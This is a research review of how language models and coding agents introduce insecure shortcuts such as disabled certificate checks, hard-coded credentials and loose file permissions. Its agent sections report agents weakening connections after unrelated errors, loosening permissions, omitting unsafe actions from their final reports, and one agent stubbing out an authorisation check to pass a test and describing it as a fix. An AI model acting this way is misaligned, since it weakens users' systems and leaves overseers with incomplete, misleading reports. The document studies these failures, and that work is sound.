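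The results fit that description. The most common types of weakness ranked in the same order in both sources: weak ciphers and hash functions, then files and connections that the program never closes, then hard-coded credentials. But a model could have learned the same patterns from GitHub projects or textbooks. The answers would also be somewhat similar because both sources responded to the same questions, and an answer to a question about the hash function MD5 is likely to use MD5.

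Firouzi, Bhatt and Ghafari (2026), in *Can Developers rely on LLMs for Secure IaC Development?*, compared the text of the code rather than its weaknesses. They took Stack Overflow questions whose accepted answer contained code and measured how closely the code from GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash matched it. On a scale where 100 means the same words in the same proportions, each model's code scored about 41 against the accepted answer, while the two models' code scored 73 against each other. This is more evidence against literal copying, but the researchers call the test preliminary, and two differently worded snippets can both switch off the same check.

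### Warnings about code that the user supplies

People often paste their own code into a question, and that code may already contain an insecure shortcut. Sajadi and colleagues tested whether models warn about such code when the user asks about something else. They searched Stack Overflow for Python and JavaScript questions that did not mention security, used CodeQL to find those with insecure code, and chose 300 of them.

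For half of the 300 questions, an answer or comment from another user had pointed out the weakness. Nobody had done so for the other half, and the researchers rewrote the code in those questions, for example by renaming variables and inserting lines that do nothing, so that the models could not rely on having seen it in training. Three researchers then read all 900 replies and looked for warnings.

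| Model | Warned when a Stack Overflow user had pointed out the weakness | Warned when nobody had and the code was rewritten |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 60 of 150 (40%) | 25 of 150 (17%) |
| Llama 3 | 42 of 150 (28%) | 19 of 150 (13%) |
| Claude 3 | 33 of 150 (22%) | 18 of 150 (12%) |

The rates in the middle column may be higher because the models memorized the threads. If the training text included the thread, it also included the comment about the weakness, and the model may have learned the warning along with the code. But the rewritten questions also contained a wider range of weaknesses, and Stack Overflow users probably comment most on the obvious ones. The experiment cannot separate these explanations.

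The question about the stray `%0A` shows how a disabled certificate check can survive a correct answer. All three models recommended Python's `strip()` function, which removes the line break from each address. With that change, the call becomes:

`requests.get(a.strip(), timeout=(2, 5), verify=False)`

Only the first argument has changed. The addresses are now clean, but the program still accepts any certificate, and none of the three replies mentioned this. Sajadi and colleagues quote a more useful reply, in which a model tells a programmer that `verify=False` skips certificate validation and links to a proper fix. They do not report how often the models warned about disabled certificate checks, so it is unclear how typical the `%0A` case is.

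The models warned most often when code wrote sensitive information to log files (31 percent of replies) or contained hard-coded passwords or keys (30 percent). They warned less often when debugging code was left switched on (14 percent) or when a user could exhaust the machine's resources (11 percent). They almost never mentioned path traversal, a weakness that lets a user reach files outside the intended directory. This may be partly because a hard-coded password is visible in the code itself, while a file path is dangerous only if an outsider can control it.

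Between 91 and 95 percent of the warnings the models did give explained the cause of the weakness, compared with 82 percent of those from Stack Overflow users, many of which were short comments.

Models recognise many more weaknesses when asked to look for them. Firouzi and colleagues collected 169 insecure snippets of server configuration from Stack Overflow and asked the models to analyse them as a security expert would. GPT-4o found the weakness in 80 percent and Gemini in 71 percent. The Sajadi experiment used different models and snippets, and most of Firouzi's snippets contained hard-coded secrets, which are relatively easy to spot. Still, the size of the gap between the two studies suggests that models leave out warnings they could have given. Length also matters. Given the same request, the models found only 42 and 51 percent of the weaknesses in complete scripts from GitHub.

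Few users ask ChatGPT about secure coding. *WildCode Revisited* (Khanmohammadi, Roy and colleagues, 2025) studied 82,843 real conversations from 2023 and 2024 in which ChatGPT had written code. A scanner flagged code in 1,214 of the English conversations, and an automatic classifier found only six messages about secure coding among users' later messages in those conversations. Sajadi and colleagues examined 3,794 conversations that developers had shared publicly and found 102 technical conversations that mentioned security. ChatGPT had raised the subject first in 69 of them, often with only a general reminder.

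### Code that models write from a description

Early studies of coding assistants reached conflicting results. In *Asleep at the Keyboard?* (2021), Pearce and colleagues had GitHub Copilot complete programs in situations where known weaknesses were likely, and about 40 percent of its suggestions were vulnerable. In *Lost at C* (2022), Sandoval, Pearce and colleagues ran a randomised trial in which 58 students wrote a shopping-list program in C, half of them with an assistant. They concluded that the assisted students produced severe bugs at a rate at most 10 percent higher than the others, and traced 63 percent of the assisted group's bugs to code that people had written. *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (2023), by Perry and colleagues, found that people with an assistant wrote less secure code and were more confident in it. Differences between the tasks may explain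 some of this disagreement. In *Security of LLM-generated Code* (2026), Morkonda, Selim and Assal note that the students in *Lost at C* were handling memory directly, so the result may not apply to other programming. Later work has confirmed that models write vulnerable code when given prompts where weaknesses are likely, but most of it tests models alone, so it does not settle whether an assistant makes a programmer's code worse.

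Morkonda and colleagues used plain-English versions of the Pearce scenarios to request Python code from seven tools, including GPT-4o, Claude 3 and Amazon's CodeWhisperer. They made 81 requests and searched the results for 12 types of weakness. Depending on the tool, 73 to 90 percent of the snippets had at least one. Because the requests were chosen to invite weaknesses, these rates are a poor guide to how often they occur in ordinary code.

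One common fault in the snippets, leaving Flask's debug mode on, resembles an insecure shortcut. Flask is a Python framework for web applications, and its debug mode shows the programmer what went wrong and provides a console for running code. If it stays on after the application goes public, an attacker may be able to use the console too. This fault accounted for about 260 of the 995 weaknesses. Some of the snippets included a comment telling the programmer to switch debug mode off for production, but the programmer still has to read the comment and remember to do it. CodeWhisperer never switched debug mode on, and Morkonda and colleagues think its makers probably designed it that way.

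Firouzi and colleagues tested how securely GPT-4o and Gemini write infrastructure as code, scripts that set up servers automatically. A bad setting in such a script can reach every server the script configures. The researchers took 341 insecure scripts from GitHub and turned the patterns they found into 89 requests. Only 7 percent of the scripts each model wrote were secure. GPT-4o returned insecure code without a warning in 75 percent of cases and insecure code with a warning in 17 percent. For Gemini, the figures were 56 and 37 percent. When the researchers added the word "secure" to the request, 44 percent of GPT-4o's scripts and 34 percent of Gemini's were still insecure and came without a warning.

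The 7 percent figure is based partly on requests that ask for the weakness itself. For example, a request could tell the model to protect passwords with SHA1, an outdated hash function. A low score on such a request shows that the model followed a bad instruction, but not how often it would choose an insecure method if the user left the choice open.

### Passwords and keys

Hard-coded credentials are the best-documented shortcut in model-written code. Morkonda and colleagues found 82 in 567 snippets. Many were the secret keys that Flask applications use to sign session cookies, which identify the logged-in user. Anyone who reads the key in the source code can forge a cookie. Given the same requests, Gemini produced 24 hard-coded credentials, IBM's watsonx produced 21, and CodeWhisperer produced none.

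CodeQL reported 36 hard-coded credentials in ChatGPT's code and 20 in the Stack Overflow answers, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.03). However, Hamer and colleagues compared the two on 25 types of weakness, so about one difference could be expected to reach significance by chance. If the difference is real, the instruction to write a compilable program may have contributed to it. A person who posts an example can leave the password for the reader to supply, for instance as an input to the function, while a model that has to write a whole program may fill in a value to complete it.

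Khanmohammadi and colleagues found strings that looked like keys in 1,380 real conversations with ChatGPT. Many were placeholders that ChatGPT had inserted for the user to replace. After removing these with a trained classifier and reading the rest, the researchers found real secrets in 111 conversations. The user had supplied the secret in 84 of them.

A placeholder exposes no secret itself, but it can still lead to a hard-coded credential. If ChatGPT writes `API_KEY = "insert_your_key"`, the natural next step is to type the real key between the quotation marks. Reading the key from an environment variable avoids this and takes about one more line. A scanner run only on the model's answer will either flag the placeholder as a real credential or report nothing, and it can't detect whether the user later inserted a real key.

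### File permissions

The evidence on permissions is limited, and some of it is reassuring. When the request was to create a file called `secret.txt`, the code Morkonda and colleagues reviewed let only the file's owner read it (mode 400) or read and write it (mode 600), whereas `chmod 777` lets every user read, write and execute a file.

The researchers also found nine cases of badly assigned permissions, one or two from each tool. That is a small part of the 995 weaknesses, but only three of the 81 requests were about permissions, which makes 21 snippets across the seven tools. If the nine cases came mainly from those snippets, the fault was fairly common among them. The researchers relied on GPT-4o to find these cases because CodeQL's rules did not catch them, so the count depends on one model's judgement.

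A request to create `secret.txt` is also very different from a question about `Permission denied`. The file's name indicates that its contents are sensitive, and no other program needs to use it. Someone with a permission error wants more access, and a narrow fix depends on which account needs it. If the question does not identify the account, the model can respond with a clarifying question, a guess, or a command that works for every account. None of these studies counts how often models recommend `chmod 777` in that situation.

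A script can also avoid permission errors by running everything as the administrator. In Ansible, a tool for setting up servers, the setting `become: yes` does this. Firouzi and colleagues describe a script by GPT-4o that used the setting for every task, whether or not the task needed it. This doesn't open any files to everyone, but a mistake in any of those tasks can damage the whole machine.

### Certificates, host keys and package signatures

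Only Hamer and colleagues give comparable figures for certificate checks. CodeQL found 13 cases of improper certificate validation in ChatGPT's code and 12 in the Stack Overflow code, plus four cases of improper host name checks in each. These numbers are too small to show that the rates are equal, but they provide no evidence that ChatGPT's code was safer in this respect. The researchers do not report how many of the cases occurred on the same questions.

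Linux package managers can check a digital signature before they install software, and the setting `gpgcheck=0` turns off this check for a package source. In an example from Firouzi and colleagues, a user's script contained this setting and downloaded over an unencrypted connection, so an attacker on the network could replace a package with a malicious one. The user asked GPT-4o for new "secure code" that would start two services and fetch a fresh list of packages. GPT-4o's script still had the check turned off, and its answer gave no warning. As in the `%0A` case, the insecure setting was already in the user's code, but here the user had explicitly asked for security.

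In another of the researchers' examples, both models failed to report the weakness recorded for a configuration file from GitHub. That weakness was a "TODO" comment, since an attacker might learn from it that the work was unfinished. The file also contains `StrictHostKeyChecking=no`, but the researchers' nine categories do not include disabled host-key or certificate checks, so the result does not show whether the models would have flagged the SSH setting.

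The other two sets of results add little. Certificate validation was not among the 12 weaknesses that Morkonda and colleagues looked for. Khanmohammadi and colleagues do not count disabled certificate checks in the real conversations, and the score they use in a separate test of five newer models could hide them. They give each weakness a weight w of 5, 3 or 1 for high, medium or low severity and take the average over all n weaknesses:

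score = (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ) / n

The score is the average weight of the weaknesses in the code, and a lower score is supposed to mean safer code. Faults in TLS configuration have a weight of 1, while SQL injection, which lets an attacker send commands to a database, has a weight of 5. Code with one SQL injection therefore scores 5. If the same code also has four disabled certificate checks, and these count as TLS configuration faults, the score falls to (5 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 1) / 5 = 1.8, even though the code has four more weaknesses. The average can be useful for comparing how severe the weaknesses are, but it cannot show how often a model disables a check.

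### Where a single answer stops

In most of these tests, the model writes one reply and the researchers grade it. Many requests describe a program to build and contain no error message, so there is no error for a shortcut to get around. Even when the question includes an error, nothing runs afterwards, so the model gets no feedback on whether its advice worked.

When a script fails behind an office proxy with `CERTIFICATE_VERIFY_FAILED`, a model asked about the error might recommend adding the company's certificate authority and then mention `verify=False` as a temporary measure for testing. A researcher would have to decide whether to count that answer as secure. The practical effect depends on which suggestion the programmer tries and whether they later remove the temporary one.

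An agent has to choose one of the two and run it. Suppose it sets `REQUESTS_CA_BUNDLE` and gets the same error again, because the script uses prepared requests, which ignore that variable. The agent now has a failed attempt in its context and an unfinished task, and `verify=False` would remove the error immediately. A single-answer test would have recorded the first attempt as secure and missed what the agent did next.

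An agent can also have an advantage over a model that is given only the question. Without access to the machine, the model can't check where the company's certificate is, or whether the machine has one. An agent can find the company's certificate authority in the operating system's certificate store, give Requests the path and rerun the script to check that it works.

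## What agents do in test environments when a task is blocked

When Kozak and colleagues gave agents ordinary installation and configuration tasks, about one run in five included an insecure command, most often one that exposed a password. In *Agent Meltdowns*, Jha, Triedman and colleagues (2026) deliberately blocked agents with harmless errors, such as a missing web page. About two in three of these runs included some kind of unsafe behaviour, and some agents weakened a connection's security even though the error had nothing to do with certificates. Neither study set out to show agents a certificate error, so both give only indirect evidence about `verify=False`.

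### Ninety-three set-up tasks

Kozak and colleagues used OpenHands, an open-source program that runs a language model's commands on a computer and returns the output. They tried it with five models dated between August 2024 and May 2025, all of which now have successors. The tasks came from SetupBench, a collection of 93 jobs such as installing a project, finding the packages it needs or configuring a database. The agents worked in a Linux container and had only OpenHands' default instructions. (The researchers tested security reminders and feedback separately.)

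The five models produced 455 runs with 12,462 steps, where a step is a single action such as a command or a file edit. An automatic detector labelled 228 steps (1.83 percent) insecure, and these came from 94 runs (20.7 percent). The counts in the table's last three columns are calculated from the percentages that the researchers report.

| Model | Insecure steps | Runs with an insecure step | Exposed credentials | Overly broad permissions | Other insecure steps |
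|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 34 of 1,784 (1.9%) | 15 of 93 (16%) | 20 | 8 | 6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 21 of 2,342 (0.9%) | 16 of 92 (17%) | 11 | 8 | 2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 38 of 1,236 (3.1%) | 17 of 85 (20%) | 26 | 6 | 6 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 62 of 3,185 (1.9%) | 21 of 92 (23%) | 44 | 13 | 5 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 73 of 3,915 (1.9%) | 25 of 93 (27%) | 52 | 10 | 11 |
| All five | 228 of 12,462 (1.8%) | 94 of 455 (21%) | 153 | 45 | 30 |

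Claude 4 Sonnet had the most insecure runs, but its rate per step was average. Its runs were the longest, at 42 steps compared with 15 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so it had more opportunities to do something insecure. The difference between 25 and 15 insecure runs out of 93 is also too small to rule out chance.

About two thirds of the insecure steps exposed a credential in a script or command. For example, one agent created a Redis database user called `benchmark_user`, with the password `benchmark_pass` visible in the command. Another 45 steps gave too many accounts access to a file or directory, as in the earlier `chmod 777` and `chmod 666` examples.

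Most of the remaining 30 steps ran a downloaded script without checking it or disabled a protection. The two published examples of unchecked downloads, `curl -LsSf ... | sh` and `curl -sSL ... | bash -s stable`, fetch the installers for uv and for RVM, a Ruby version manager. Both download from the toolmaker's own site with the certificate check on. Toolmakers publish such commands as installation instructions, so an agent could easily have learned them from official documentation.

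Disabled protections are the class closest to switching off a certificate check. The published examples are the SSH login without a host-key check mentioned earlier and a configuration file that gives a production database the user `root` and an empty password. Claude 4 Sonnet took four steps that disabled a protection. Even if all 30 remaining steps had done so, they would make up only one step in 415. None of the published examples switches off a TLS certificate check.

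The researchers define this last class as disabling a protection to avoid an obstacle, but they do not report whether an error came just before each insecure step. Some of the 228 steps, including the `chmod 777` example, were precautions, so the total does not measure how often agents respond to an error with an insecure shortcut.

### How many insecure steps the detector missed

The detector is a prompted GPT-4o that reads each step together with the task and the agent's stated reasoning. To avoid false alarms, Kozak and colleagues instructed it to label a step secure if the agent was following the task or if there was any doubt, and to flag open file permissions only if the agent had no justification for them.

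In the earlier results, the detector found 11 of 18 insecure steps (61 percent recall) with no false alarms (100 percent precision). The researchers measured this on the same 500 labelled steps they used to refine the instructions, so the detector may do worse on other steps. Eighteen insecure steps are also too few for precise estimates. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 72 to 100 percent for precision and from about 36 to 83 percent for recall. The detector's overall accuracy of 98.6 percent is only 2.2 percentage points higher than the 96.4 percent it would have scored by labelling every step secure.

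If the detector missed the same share of insecure steps in the full data, the true number would be about 373, or 3 percent of all steps. The share of insecure runs would probably rise too, since some of the missed steps would be in runs that now count as secure. But most of the missed steps in the labelled sample were borderline, so the size of the undercount depends partly on how strict the standard is.

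### Why insecure steps cluster in certain runs

The average run had 12,462 / 455 ≈ 27.4 steps. If every step had the same 1.83 percent chance of being insecure, regardless of the task and of earlier steps, the share of runs with at least one insecure step would be

1 − (1 − 0.0183)^27.4 ≈ 0.40

The actual share was 20.7 percent, so the insecure steps were concentrated in 94 runs instead of about 180, with an average of 2.4 in each.

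Part of the gap arises because runs differ in length, and a long run can contain several insecure steps by chance. Repeating the calculation for each model accounts for differences in average run length between models, but not for differences among runs of the same model. The expected share for Claude 4 Sonnet is then 55 percent, still twice the actual 27 percent. For GPT-4.1, the expected share is 20 percent and the actual share is 17 percent, so its insecure steps hardly cluster.

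The clusters probably reflect the tasks. An agent creating a database user may need to type a password several times, while an agent compiling a library may never need one. An agent that puts the password in one command may do the same in every later command that logs in, and the detector counts each of them. The 228 insecure steps may therefore come from far fewer separate choices.

The first insecure step usually came in the second half of a run. Kozak and colleagues suggest that models become less aware of security as a task goes on. The order of the work could also explain this, because an agent usually installs software before it creates accounts and starts services, and passwords and permissions mainly come up in those later stages.

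### Whether the tasks supplied the passwords

Some of the exposed passwords may have come from the task instructions. The names `benchmark_user` and `benchmark_pass` appear in both the Redis example and a MySQL example, and an agent would be unlikely to invent the same names twice. A benchmark also needs a known login to check automatically that the database works, so its tasks may well specify one. If so, the agent was following instructions and did not choose the password to get past an error.

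The detector's instructions to GPT-4o were to accept anything the task required, which is evidence against this explanation. But GPT-4o may not have applied that rule consistently, or it may have flagged how the agent handled the password rather than the password itself. An agent given a password does not have to type it into a command, since the database program can read it from a protected file.

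Kozak and colleagues do not report how many of the 153 credential steps used a password from the task, though comparing the flagged steps with the task texts would show this. Without that comparison, the credential steps, which are the largest category, are weak evidence that agents take shortcuts when blocked. The other categories contain 75 insecure steps, or 0.6 percent of the total.

### Why insecure runs failed more often

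With GPT-4.1, the agent completed the task in 55.3 percent of the secure runs but 31.2 percent of the insecure ones. The other four models showed a gap in the same direction. Task difficulty could produce this gap even if the shortcuts did not cause the failures, because harder tasks lead to more errors and so to more shortcuts.

Suppose an agent attempts 50 easy tasks and 50 hard ones. It completes 80 percent of the easy tasks and 20 percent of the hard ones, and it takes an insecure step in 10 percent of the easy runs and 40 percent of the hard ones. The insecure steps have no effect on success. Of the 25 insecure runs (5 easy and 20 hard), 8 succeed, or 32 percent. Of the 75 secure runs (45 easy and 30 hard), 42 succeed, or 56 percent. This gap is almost the same as GPT-4.1's, but in this example it comes entirely from task difficulty.

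GPT-4.1 also had only 16 insecure runs, so one more success would have raised its rate by six percentage points. Comparing the models suggests the opposite. Claude 4 Sonnet completed the most tasks and had the most insecure runs, while GPT-4o completed the fewest (32 of 93) and had the fewest insecure runs. To measure a shortcut's effect on success, researchers would have to run the same task many times with the shortcut available in only half of the runs.

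### Harmless errors introduced on purpose

In SetupBench, errors arise from the tasks themselves, so their effect is hard to separate from that of task difficulty. Jha and colleagues separated the two by controlling when errors occurred. They gave agents simple requests, such as summarising a file or analysing the data at a web address. Each request had one version that worked and one that failed with a particular error. No one tried to attack or mislead the agents in either version.

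The researchers used seven errors. The four on the agent's own machine were a missing file, a missing software package, a file the agent did not have permission to read, and a file that only an administrator could open. The three on the web were a 404 error (the server has no page at that address), a 429 error (the client has sent too many requests), and a page that arrived incomplete.

Most runs used one of four agent systems, OpenAI's Codex, Magentic-One, HAL Generalist Agent or Claw Code, with models from OpenAI, Google and xAI. A small pilot added Claude Code with Anthropic's Opus 4.8. A language model checked each run's record for 13 kinds of unsafe behaviour and rated the severity of any it found. Experts reviewed 260 behaviours from GPT-5 runs and agreed with the checking model's choice of category 96.5 percent of the time.

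Of the 2,000 runs with an error, 1,297 (64.9 percent) contained at least one medium- or high-severity behaviour. In 406 successful runs without an error, the grader found one medium-severity behaviour, two low-severity behaviours and no high-severity ones. Since the requests were the same, the errors very probably triggered the unsafe behaviour.

The 64.9 percent rate covers 13 behaviours, most of which are not insecure shortcuts. The most common behaviours in the GPT-5 runs included searching the web far beyond the requested page and contacting a stranger, or preparing to, about the missing data. The rate also depends heavily on the error. It was 91.7 percent after a 429 error but 10.6 percent after a missing package, the error most like those an agent meets when installing software.

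Some of the requests were impossible to fulfil. For example, the data file behind the 404 error did not exist, so the agent could only report failure. But a certificate error behind an office proxy has a safe fix, and an agent that finds it can finish the task. Agents may therefore behave better with solvable errors than they did in this experiment.

### Weakened connections after 404 and 429 errors

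Jha and colleagues tested GPT-5 more than any other model, with 912 error runs across the four main agent systems. They report 95 cases of weakened transport security, in which the agent removed or proposed to remove a connection's protection. Seventy came after a 404 error, 24 after a 429 error and one after an incomplete page. The table shows the 404 and 429 cases, along with the cases of changed permissions.

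| Agent system with GPT-5 | Weakened connection after a 404 error (120 runs each) | Weakened connection after a 429 error (18 runs each) | Changed permissions after a permission error (36 runs each) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claw Code | 37 | 13 | 0 |
| Codex | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| HAL Generalist Agent | 4 | 6 | 3 |
| Magentic-One | 26 | 3 | 10 |
| Total | 70 | 24 | 13 |

There were more weakened connections after 404 errors than after 429 errors, mainly because the researchers ran the 404 test far more often. Per run, weakened connections were about twice as common after a 429 error (24 cases in 72 runs) as after a 404 error (70 in 480).

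Switching off the certificate check does not fix a 404 or 429 error. Over HTTPS, the encrypted form of web traffic, a server sends these errors only after the client has accepted its certificate. If a program receives "404 Not Found", the check has already succeeded, and repeating the request with `curl -k` will not retrieve the missing page. An agent that tries `-k` at this point is probably working through the usual remedies for a failed download without diagnosing the error. This would be the same trial and error used by the system administrators who loosened one permission after another, except that here the certificate check was unrelated to the error.

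The 95 cases include disabled certificate checks, switches from HTTPS to unencrypted HTTP, and proposals that the agent never carried out. In one published record, an agent responded to a 404 error by requesting the same file over HTTP. This makes slightly more sense than disabling the certificate check with `-k`, because a server can be set up to answer HTTP and HTTPS requests differently, but it exposes the traffic to anyone on the network. Jha and colleagues do not say how many of the 95 cases were of each kind.

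More capable models weakened connections more often. The frequency rose steadily from GPT-4o through GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4, and from the smallest version of GPT-5.4 to the largest. The researchers think stronger models are better at finding ways, including unsafe ones, around an obstacle. These comparisons used fewer runs than the main GPT-5 tests, so the trend is less certain than the GPT-5 totals.

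### Whether the test environment caused certificate errors

The test environment could also have caused some of these cases. To produce the web errors, Jha and colleagues routed traffic through mitmproxy, a program that intercepts encrypted connections. A tool that did not trust mitmproxy's certificate authority would have reported a certificate error. If an agent used `-k` after such an error, it was responding to a real certificate problem that the experiment had accidentally created.

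The tool that received the 404 error must normally have trusted the proxy, or it would have stopped before receiving the server's answer. But when one tool fails, an agent often tries another. It may switch from a browser to curl or a Python script, and these can use different lists of trusted authorities. In the Claude Code pilot, an agent that inspected its settings found certificate paths pointing to mitmproxy. This suggests that the researchers had configured at least some tools to trust it, but they do not say whether they did so for every tool in every agent system.

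The runs without an introduced error are evidence against this explanation. If certificate errors had been common in the test environment, some agents should have switched off the certificate check in those runs too, and the grader would have rated that at least medium. It found only one behaviour of that severity in 406 runs. However, all of these runs succeeded, so the first tool probably worked and the agent had little reason to try another. Certificate errors that appeared only with a second tool would not have shown up.

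Claw Code accounts for 51 of the 95 cases and Codex for only 5, although both used GPT-5. The two systems may handle errors differently, or their tools may differ in whether they trust the proxy. The researchers could check by counting how many of the 95 records contain a certificate error before the agent weakened the connection. If few do, agents probably try `-k` routinely after a failed download. If most do, the experiment would instead show how agents respond to a proxy their tools do not trust, which is closer to the situation in a company office.

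### Permission errors

In 144 GPT-5 runs across the four agent systems, permissions kept the agent from reading a file. In 13 of these runs, the agent changed the file's permissions, made a copy that others could read, or tried to do something similar. Magentic-One accounted for 10 of the 13. Jha and colleagues do not say how many involved `chmod 777`.

Agents had little reason to change file permissions in the test. On Linux, only a file's owner or an administrator can change its permissions, and an agent with administrator rights can read the file without changing them. The test account could use those rights without a password, and the grader recorded 66 cases in which an agent used them, tried to use them or checked whether it could. Agents might change permissions more often in a setup task where another program needs lasting access to the file.

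Agents suggested workarounds to the user more often than they weakened permissions themselves. In 64 cases across the same 144 runs, the agent suggested loosening permissions, rerunning the task with administrator rights or supplying the protected content some other way. This is the nearest available figure for how often models recommend `chmod` after a permission error, but it combines several kinds of advice. Some of that advice may have been reasonable. If a user wants a summary of their own file, giving the agent's account permission to read that one file is a sensible fix, and the suggestion leaves the decision to the user.

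### How often agents told the user

Jha and colleagues checked whether the agent's final answer mentioned each unsafe behaviour. Across all models and agent systems, it mentioned 51 percent of behaviours of medium or high severity. Many of the others were plans or failed attempts, which an agent might reasonably leave out, but the final answer also omitted 41 percent of the behaviours that the agent had carried out successfully.

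With GPT-5, Codex reported 86 percent of its behaviours and HAL Generalist Agent 75 percent, while Claw Code and Magentic-One each reported about 55 percent. Claw Code and Magentic-One account for 80 of the 95 weakened connections. The reporting rates cover all 13 kinds of behaviour, so the rate for disabled certificate checks alone could differ.

GPT-5 reported 74 percent of the behaviours it had carried out, while the newer GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 reported 42 and 44 percent. In the pilot with Claude Code and Opus 4.8, the agent did not report 32 percent of behaviours of medium or high severity.

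The grader counted only what appeared in the final answer. A user who watched the run could have seen `curl -k` among the commands, but people often use agents so they do not have to watch. An unreported `chmod` is more likely to cause trouble later than a single unreported download with `-k`, because the file's permissions stay loose.

### Credentials and disabled checks in tests of unrequested actions

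Two 2026 benchmarks test whether agents take actions the user has not authorised while doing ordinary tasks. One of them, *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), includes a group of 30 scenarios in which the agent can make progress by disabling a safeguard. Google's Gemini CLI overstepped in 35.3 percent of its runs on these scenarios, and OpenHands in 3.3 percent. The researchers designed the scenarios to make overstepping tempting, so the rates do not apply to everyday work.

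In one scenario, a test of an administrator page fails with the message "unauthorized", and the user asks the agent to make the test pass. Claude Code, running Sonnet 4.6, rewrote the function that was supposed to check the user's login. The new version had only a comment in place of the check and let everyone in. The agent showed the user this code but described it as a fix. According to the agent, the original function had rejected everyone, so some change was necessary. A proper fix would have admitted only administrators. Qu and colleagues call the agent's explanation a rationalisation of a strategic choice, but we can't tell from a single answer whether the agent recognised the security problem.

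*SNARE* (Qu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), the other benchmark, includes an example with credentials. The user asks the agent to move an old database to a new structure and reuse the existing configuration. The project folder contains a file with login details for the production database, the one that real users depend on. Four combinations of agent and model copied the live connection address from this file into the migration script, where anyone who is later given the script can see it. They could have used the environment variable `$PROD_DATABASE_URL` instead.

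The user's request to reuse the existing configuration could count as permission to read that file, but it does not require the agent to copy the file's contents into a script. The address quoted from one run names the server and the database but includes no password, so an outsider could not log in with the address alone if the database requires a password.

*SNARE*'s overall rates are less useful here, because they count a run as a violation if the agent adds or deletes any file. Creating the migration script the user requested may thus count as a violation, even if the script contains no credentials. This rule may help explain why OpenHands had the highest average rate in *SNARE* (36 percent) even though it had the lowest rates in the earlier benchmark (between 0.2 and 4.5 percent, depending on the model).

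*SNARE* also has a scenario in which a certificate error blocks the task, so it is the closest of these tests to the example of the Python script behind a company proxy. Its main results combine that scenario with many others, so they do not show how often agents switched off the certificate check.

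## What agents leave in real repositories

An agent's changes to a real project can stay in the code for years, whereas a test container disappears when the run ends. Researchers who searched public repositories for weaknesses left by agents found many in configuration files. Most of these are loose references to outside software, and disabled certificate checks are rare. People, rather than agents, introduced most of the real passwords and keys.

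### How researchers recognise an agent's work

Most of this research uses AIDev, a public collection of pull requests by five coding agents: OpenAI Codex, Devin, GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code. The August 2025 version holds more than 456,000 pull requests (Rabbi, Turzo and colleagues, 2026, *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests*). Researchers usually keep only repositories with more than 100 stars (GitHub's bookmarks), because popular projects are more likely to review their code. That leaves 33,596 pull requests in 2,807 repositories, dating from December 2024 to July 2025. Codex opened 21,799 of them, or 65 percent (Kraishan, 2026, *Not All Agents Are Equal*), so an average over this subset mostly describes Codex as it was in mid-2025.

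Some agents open pull requests from their own GitHub accounts. Others work on a programmer's machine and commit under the programmer's name. Claude Code adds a `Co-authored-by` line to these commit messages by default, which makes its work easy to find, as *Agentic Much?* (2026) points out. In *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026), GitGuardian, which sells tools for finding leaked secrets, classifies a commit as AI-assisted if a known agent account made it or if the message names an AI tool as co-author.

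Both signals miss some agent code, since a programmer can remove the co-author line. *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (2026) tries to reduce the problem by selecting repositories that contain agents' configuration files and then searching commit authors and co-authors for several agents. Unmarked agent code still ends up in the human comparison group and makes the two groups look more alike. Human code also gets counted as agent code when a person adds commits to a pull request that an agent opened.

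### Security smells in high-risk files

In *Trust but Verify?*, Sakib, Banik and Jadliwala (2026) examined 16,112 file changes in 4,022 pull requests from AIDev. They selected files where a mistake is likely to affect security: shell scripts, infrastructure as code, files that hold secrets, and settings for continuous integration (CI), which builds and tests each change automatically. They looked only at the lines that each pull request added. They found 8,701 security smells, and 1,563 of the pull requests (38.9 percent) had at least one.

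| Category | What it includes | Smells |
|---|---|---|
| Supply-chain integrity | Outside components named by a movable tag, installs without a fixed version | 7,160 (82.3%) |
| Excessive privilege | Containers that run as administrator, files anyone can write to, `sudo`, broad CI permissions | 835 (9.6%) |
| Secrets | Hard-coded keys, tokens and other credentials | 294 (3.4%) |
| Missing hardening | Debug modes, secrets in logs, disabled encryption | 163 (1.9%) |
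| Open network access | Services that accept connections from any network, public-access settings | 153 (1.8%) |
| Unprotected transport | Unencrypted addresses, disabled TLS, weak ciphers | 96 (1.1%) |

A CI file usually refers to an outside component by a tag such as `v4`. Whoever controls the component can move that tag to different code, so an attacker who takes over their account can run code in every project that uses the tag. Naming the exact commit prevents this. Using a tag is a real weakness but not an insecure shortcut, because it doesn't get past an error by removing a protection.

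Disabled certificate checks belong to the smallest category, which contains 96 smells. Even if all 96 were disabled checks, there would be only one for every 168 file changes. `chmod 777` falls under excessive privilege, but that category also includes containers that run as administrator, so its total doesn't measure how many files an agent opened to everyone.

Hard-coded credentials made up 99.6 percent of the smells rated critical. The data contained only 294 credential smells, so at most about 295 of the 8,701 smells can have been critical. The 99.6 percent and the 38.9 percent therefore describe very different numbers of cases.

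### How well the judge models worked

Sakib and colleagues used two language models as judges, Qwen3.6-35B and Gemma-4-26B. Each model read the added lines and gave a category, a severity and a reason for any smell it found. The researchers counted a smell if either model reported it. This finds more of the real smells than one model would, but it also includes both models' false alarms.

To test the judges, the researchers compared them with human labels for 376 changes. Precision was 0.908 and recall was 0.775. Suppose the judges flag 1,000 changes. About 908 of these are correct by the human standard, and they make up 77.5 percent of the changes that deserved a flag, so the true number is

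908 / 0.775 ≈ 1,172

The judges therefore probably undercount smells slightly overall. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.789, where 1 is perfect agreement.

This test provides little evidence about the rarer categories. A random sample of 376 changes would contain about seven smells involving secrets and two involving unprotected transport. The judges could have missed most disabled certificate checks without much effect on the overall scores.

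### What the choice of files does to the rate

The 38.9 percent figure applies to pull requests that touch high-risk files. Sakib and colleagues report a flag rate of 87.6 percent for CI and Docker files, where movable tags are common. If they started from the usual 33,596 pull requests, the 1,563 with a smell are 4.7 percent of the total. The true share could be higher because nobody examined the remaining files, but a pull request that only corrects a Python function cannot contain a movable tag in a CI file.

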